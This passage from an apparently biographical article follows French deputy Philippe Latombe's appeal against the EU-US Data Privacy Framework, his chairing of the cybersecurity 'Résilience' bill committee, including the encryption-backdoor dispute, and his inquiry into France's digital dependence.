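The Commission had asked the General Court to dismiss the case, arguing that Latombe lacked standing, the legal right to bring it. The judges did not decide whether he had standing. They wrote that they could go straight to his arguments because he would lose anyway.

The judges also assessed American law as it stood on 10 July 2023. In an action for annulment, EU courts ask whether a decision was lawful when the institution adopted it, so later events cannot make it unlawful. The date mattered because President Donald Trump had dismissed the three Democratic members of the oversight board early in 2025, leaving it without a quorum. The judges' description of a bipartisan board was therefore largely out of date by the time they ruled. Allioui argues that the Court of Justice has previously taken later circumstances into account, and so might not accept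 this approach.

### The appeal

Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025 to the Court of Justice, where appeals can cover only points of law. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) lists four grounds. In two of them, he argues that the General Court misjudged the rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges, and that it was wrong to treat the form of the review court's founding text as unimportant.

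The other two concern bulk collection. Latombe maintains that Schrems II does require prior authorisation, and that the General Court wrongly put aside other European judgments on surveillance. He also objects that the US president can secretly update the list of purposes for which agencies may collect data in bulk, and says the General Court contradicted itself in accepting this. He asks the Court of Justice to annul the framework or, failing that, to send the case back.

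Latombe does not challenge the use of July 2023 as the reference date in any of his four grounds of appeal. He is therefore still mainly attacking the framework as Biden and the Commission designed it, not what has happened to it under Trump.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Court of Justice will decide these questions. In the Cross-Border Data Forum's *The Future of the EU-U.S. DPF* (2025), a panel discussion, the law professor Theodore Christakis predicted that it would find the case inadmissible. An individual must normally show that a decision affects him differently from other people, and Latombe is one of millions whose data crosses the Atlantic. A looser rule for some general acts still requires a direct effect, but the framework only permits transfers, leaving companies to decide whether to make them. Christakis added that the Court must examine standing even if nobody raises it.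 Joe Jones, of the privacy professionals' association IAPP, and Kenneth Propp, who teaches EU law at Georgetown, expected the judges to want to rule on such an important matter. Nash saw a reasonable chance that they would not.

Christakis's argument is about what the law requires, while Jones and Propp were predicting how judges would behave. Standing looks like Latombe's greatest legal difficulty. If he loses on standing, the Court will not have decided whether the framework is valid, and someone else can still challenge it through a national court. If he wins outright, companies that rely on the framework will need another legal basis for their transfers, such as standard contract clauses. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) warned businesses that the consequences could be major. Companies have still kept joining the framework,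 with more than 2,800 certified by October 2025 and more than 3,700 participating by November 2026.

Duball (2026) reports in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* that Latombe was still waiting for a ruling on 19 November 2026. Louisa Klingvall, a Commission official, called his complaint "very wide", almost the opposite of Nash's description, and said the Commission would keep defending the system.

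By then a US Supreme Court ruling had also put the framework at risk. On 29 June 2026 the court decided in Trump v. Slaughter that the president could dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces companies' promises under the framework, without cause. In noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, Schrems called on the European Commission to withdraw the adequacy decision. The European Data Protection Board, to which the CNIL belongs, asked for a review in July. Klingvall replied that the judgment chiefly concerned the framework's commercial side, not the government access to data that Latombe is contesting. But Propp had warned in 2025 that a strong ruling on presidential power could also make the review court's independence untenable. Schrems's lawyers were already drafting a new challenge relying on the Slaughter judgment.

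## Chairing the cybersecurity bill and the inquiry into digital dependence

Latombe has chaired the special committee on the cybersecurity bill since 2025. He could challenge the Data Privacy Framework on his own, but as a committee president he has relied on the government to schedule debates and on other deputies to write the text. The bill waited about a year for a debate in the full Assembly, where deputies removed a guarantee that his committee had strengthened.

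### What the bill would change

The bill on the resilience of critical infrastructure and cybersecurity, or "Résilience" bill, brings French law into line with three EU texts, which Latombe explained at a hearing on 10 June 2025, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 10* (2025). One is a directive on keeping vital services running, and another, NIS 2, sets cybersecurity duties for a wide range of organisations. The third, DORA, is a regulation on the ability of banks and other financial firms to withstand computer failures and attacks. Latombe presided over the work of four rapporteurs, one for each part of the bill and Éric Bothorel as general rapporteur.

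NIS 2 brings the largest change. The number of organisations with stricter cybersecurity duties would rise from 500 to between 15,000 and 18,000, across 18 critical sectors (LCP, *Cybersécurité*, 2026). They include companies, public agencies and local authorities. ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, would have wider powers to inspect them, and they could face penalties for breaking the rules. If hackers hit a hospital or an electricity supplier, ANSSI could order it to warn the people affected or announce the attack itself (Loupia, *Projet de loi NIS 2*, 2026).

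At the June hearing with CNIL officials, Latombe began by declaring that he sat on the CNIL's college. His questions were mostly about overlapping responsibilities. A stolen customer file can be both a cybersecurity failure, which ANSSI handles, and a breach of data protection law, which the CNIL handles. The bill ruled out a second fine if the CNIL had already imposed one for the same failings. Latombe asked which authority would take charge if a cyberattack came to light first and the leak of personal data only later. He also asked whether companies could send a single incident report to ANSSI, the CNIL and the financial regulators, as many of them wanted.

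Michel Combot, the CNIL's director of technology, was unenthusiastic about a single report. He said that each authority needed different information and that the CNIL's procedure kept it from receiving data it did not need. His colleague Victor Nicolle preferred that ANSSI and the CNIL alert each other before either began a case.

Latombe also passed on a complaint from other witnesses that companies faced penalties while local authorities did not. The CNIL's officials replied that they had already penalised local authorities. In 2022 they sent formal notices to 22 towns that had not appointed a data protection officer, and in the next three months they recorded 2,000 appointments. The notices apparently prompted many other authorities to act, though appointing an officer is much easier than securing a network.

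### Encryption and a year of delay

The bill stalled over a clause on encrypted messaging. Services such as WhatsApp and Signal use end-to-end encryption, so only the sender and the recipient can read a message. Early in 2025, during debate on a drug trafficking bill, deputies refused to require backdoors, which are deliberate weaknesses that would let investigators read messages. Senators responded by adding article 16 bis to the cybersecurity bill, against the government's wishes. The article barred the state from imposing backdoors on providers.

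That autumn, Latombe's special committee approved and widened the article banning backdoors, according to LCP's *Loi sur la cybersécurité* (2026). In his foreword to Chatelain's *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête sur les dépendances structurelles* (2026), he later stressed that the committee had passed the bill unanimously. He was therefore ready to put the ban into law, although a vote on a whole bill doesn't show how much any one deputy cared about this article. The ban doesn't conflict with his support for police cameras, because a camera gives the police a new tool, whereas a backdoor could also help criminals and foreign states read private messages.

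The bill then stalled for about a year. Several members of parliament, whom LCP did not name, told it that the intelligence services had blocked the bill, above all the DGSI, which handles domestic intelligence. The way the deadlock ended supports their account. Parliamentary time was also short, which Boero (2026) mentions alongside the encryption dispute in *La loi NIS2 encore reportée, nouveau camouflet pour la cybersécurité en France*.

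France was due to apply NIS 2 by 17 October 2024. In July 2026 Latombe hoped that the threat of a case before the Court of Justice and a fine would persuade the government to schedule the bill. In September he held meetings to revive it, according to La Lettre. Deputies had heard that the debate might start on 21 September, but it did not, and one planned for 7 October was also postponed. Later that month Afnum, which represents digital manufacturers, called for the protection of end-to-end encryption, as ConstructionBTP's *Cybersécurité* (2026) reported.

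A bargain with the government finally brought the bill to the chamber on 9 November. Anne Le Hénanff, the digital minister, promised that the government would not try to weaken encrypted messaging before the end of the parliamentary session. In return, the government wanted article 16 bis removed. Before joining the government, Le Hénanff had been the special committee's rapporteur for the part of the bill on NIS 2. It is unclear how much Latombe's meetings contributed to the bargain.

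Deputies deleted the article on 10 November by 69 votes to 37, with one abstention, according to Baba Aissa (2026), in *Loi Résilience*. Opponents argued that its wording was too broad and would rule out intelligence techniques that the law already allowed. This objection is serious, but it could also have justified narrowing the article instead of deleting it.

The bill moved forward again after the deletion of the ban on backdoors, which Latombe's committee had strengthened. The deletion does not allow the state to impose backdoors, since the ban had never come into force and the government would still need a new law. But the Assembly gave up a lasting guarantee in exchange for a promise that expires with the session, which normally ends in June.

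On 17 November the Assembly passed the bill by 464 votes to 64. By then the European Commission had taken France to court over the delay. Deputies and senators still had to agree on a common version. Article 16 bis could return in those negotiations because the senators had written it. MacSouverain's *Chiffrement, deux démocraties, deux façons de le fragiliser* (2026) calls the joint committee of the two houses the last chance to restore it. That is slightly too strong, because the bill would go back to both houses if the committee failed.

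### The inquiry into digital dependence

While the bill was waiting, Latombe took on a second presidency, of a committee of inquiry into France's dependence on foreign digital technology. The Greens' group in the Assembly, Écologiste et Social, had used its right to demand the inquiry. In such cases, the relevant permanent committee checks only whether the request meets the legal conditions, not whether the inquiry is a good idea. Latombe made this check for the Law Committee in January 2026, before becoming the inquiry's president. Cyrielle Chatelain, from Écologiste et Social, became its rapporteur.

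The committee heard 112 people in 45 hearings between 10 March and 20 May. The witnesses included Max Schrems, Arthur Mensch of the French AI company Mistral, and the heads of Microsoft and Google in France. Cédric O, who had defended the Health Data Hub's choice of Microsoft in 2021, also testified. Chatelain sent written questions to ministries, social security bodies and operators of vital services.

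She found that French administrations depended almost everywhere on three American software suppliers, Microsoft, Oracle and VMware. American companies accounted for nearly 80% of purchases from the administrations' 50 largest software suppliers. She estimated that public bodies, including local authorities, spent €1.5 billion a year on software from outside Europe, and that they could already replace €1 billion of it. The second estimate is more debatable because changing software also means moving data and retraining staff.

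Chatelain's findings on data storage were less bleak. She judged that SecNumCloud, the security certificate Latombe had wanted to strengthen in 2021, was limiting the risks for central government. The justice, culture and social affairs ministries still used some cloud services that violated state policy, and operators of vital services relied heavily on non-European ones. She considered the Health Data Hub's original choice of Microsoft a failure for both data protection and performance. The Hub was finally leaving Microsoft, which she cited as proof that alternatives existed.

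She attributed the dependence partly to a lack of skills. The ministries that relied most on American products had the fewest digital specialists of their own. Some had outsourced more than 60% of their digital work, and in extreme cases 90%, so that even the project manager was a contractor. Public purchasing bodies also misjudged suppliers' nationality. One counted Amazon as European because its regional parent company was in Ireland.

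### Could the United States switch services off?

Chatelain also looked at what might happen if Washington used this dependence as a weapon. The clearest case was Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, who lost access to American digital services and payment cards, even in Europe, after the United States sanctioned him. Some European banks and insurers also cut people off because they feared trouble in the American market.

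At the closing session on 8 July, Latombe cited a more recent example. The American government had just blocked access to the latest models from the AI company Anthropic, and he said that the "kill switch" was now a reality, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 47* (2026). The episode shows that Washington can withdraw a service at short notice. It is weaker evidence that Washington would single out France. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw the models altogether, and access returned on 1 July.

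Chatelain also pointed out that in the second half of 2025 the American government had sent Microsoft more than 5,500 requests for data and Google more than 60,000, and that Google had complied with 89% of those it received. These totals do not show how many of the requests sought Europeans' data.

### AI and data centres

Chatelain devoted one of her 14 chapters to AI and was cautious about its economic effects. She said that investment far exceeded even the most optimistic estimates of revenue, but left open whether this was a bubble. According to her, witnesses acknowledged that no study had shown that AI improved companies' return on investment. She found the effect on jobs too uncertain to predict and recommended that unions, employers and researchers monitor it together.

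Chatelain was more definite about who owned the companies the state had come to rely on. The government planned to give a million public employees an assistant based on Mistral's models, and in June it had chosen the French company ChapsVision to replace the American firm Palantir at the DGSI. She wanted the state to hold a "golden share" in both Mistral and ChapsVision, which would let it block a sale of strategic assets. Parliament would first have to amend the law, and Bpifrance, the public investment bank, would have to raise its stake in Mistral from 2% to the required 5%.

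Chatelain's most contentious proposal was about data centres. RTE, the French grid operator, had reserved 15 gigawatts of connections for them, equal to 24% of the capacity of France's nuclear plants. Only 1.4 gigawatts were for European operators. The largest American cloud companies had 2 gigawatts, other non-European operators 2.5, and investors who did not specialise in data centres 9. Chatelain expected the American cloud companies to rent most of the investors' capacity, because they could afford it. That is plausible, but she inferred it from the hearings, and the final users were still unknown.

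Chatelain called for a moratorium on these projects that would apply to American cloud companies and all other developers from outside Europe, as well as to investment funds, property companies and any data centre not intended for European users. By her figures, it could stop about nine-tenths of the reserved capacity. The government, meanwhile, was speeding up construction. She expected critics to say that a moratorium would deter foreign investors and halt the development of AI, and replied that nobody had properly examined whether the projects would benefit the public.

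### What Latombe supported and disputed

The committee adopted the report on 8 July, with six members present. This made it the committee's official report, but the 18 recommendations and 29 proposals in it are explicitly Chatelain's. She described the recommendations as fairly uncontroversial and said the government could adopt them quickly. The proposals were more ambitious and included removing Microsoft from schools.

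Latombe's foreword focuses more on the diagnosis than the remedies. He compared himself to Cassandra, the prophet nobody believed, and regretted that many politicians had become interested in the subject only after Trump's return. He complained that France had made little progress since his 2021 report. In a separate contribution, he supported a full digital ministry, which he had wanted since 2021, and a "Buy European Act" to favour European suppliers in public contracts. He also suggested that France keep copies of its most important data on servers abroad, under French legal protection, as Estonia does in Luxembourg.

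He called the moratorium a bad idea, writing that a large data centre costs tens of billions of dollars and that France cannot build one without foreign money. He also wanted to use the country's cheap, low-carbon nuclear electricity. He proposed instead letting foreign companies invest in joint ventures under French control, as China did in the 1990s. This addresses the funding problem better than Chatelain's proposal, but China could impose such terms because foreign companies badly wanted access to its market. France has less to offer and must also follow EU investment rules.

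Latombe and Chatelain were closer on public aid for technology companies. Chatelain proposed that a company repay its start-up grants and research tax credits if its owners sold it to a buyer from outside Europe. She credited the idea to Latombe, who had proposed it during the 2026 budget debate. When Virginie Duby-Muller, a conservative deputy, objected that this would punish companies that often had little choice about leaving, Latombe suggested reducing the sum due over three to five years and letting the buyer include it in the purchase price. Chatelain agreed with the gradual reduction but expected that she and Latombe would differ on other aspects of repayment.

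Open-source software caused more discussion. Chatelain's written proposal would make it compulsory in public contracts by 2030, but at the session she spoke only of reserving a share of public purchasing for its suppliers. Vincent Thiébaut, a centre-right deputy who had worked with open-source software, warned that it did not guarantee sovereignty and could be expensive to maintain. Nicolas Bonnet, a Green, replied that costs fall as more people use and improve the same program. Latombe took neither side, saying that some projects depended on two volunteers and others on hundreds of thousands of people, and that the EU needed a common definition. In 2021 he had been more willing to make open-source software compulsory.

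As president, Latombe also had to decide how much the committee could publish. He and Chatelain withheld some tax figures and contract prices because so few companies dominated the market that readers could have identified which ones the figures described. Chatelain hesitated over naming Khazna, an Emirati company expected to build the first part of a large AI data centre project. Latombe noted that people could already find this information, and when she decided to keep the name, he said he would take legal responsibility.

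### The request for an inquiry into cyberattacks

The inquiry left out cyberattacks, and its two leaders gave different reasons. Chatelain said six months was too short to study them properly. Latombe wrote that the committee had expected parliament to pass the cybersecurity bill soon, a belief he admitted was "perhaps illusory". Seven weeks later, with the bill still pending, he asked for a separate committee of inquiry into the attacks on public bodies since January.

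By November, LCP was listing data leaks at France Travail, the tax administration, the national register of bank accounts, the agency that issues identity documents, and the housing and education ministries. Hackers had even targeted ANSSI. An inquiry could question the people responsible for these systems under oath, whereas the bill mainly creates duties for the future.

Latombe cannot create an inquiry alone. He needs a majority in the Assembly or a group willing to use its right to demand one, as the Greens did for the inquiry he had just chaired. Criminal investigations could be another obstacle, because a committee of inquiry may not examine facts already subject to court proceedings. His request had led to no known inquiry by the time the Assembly passed the cybersecurity bill in November.
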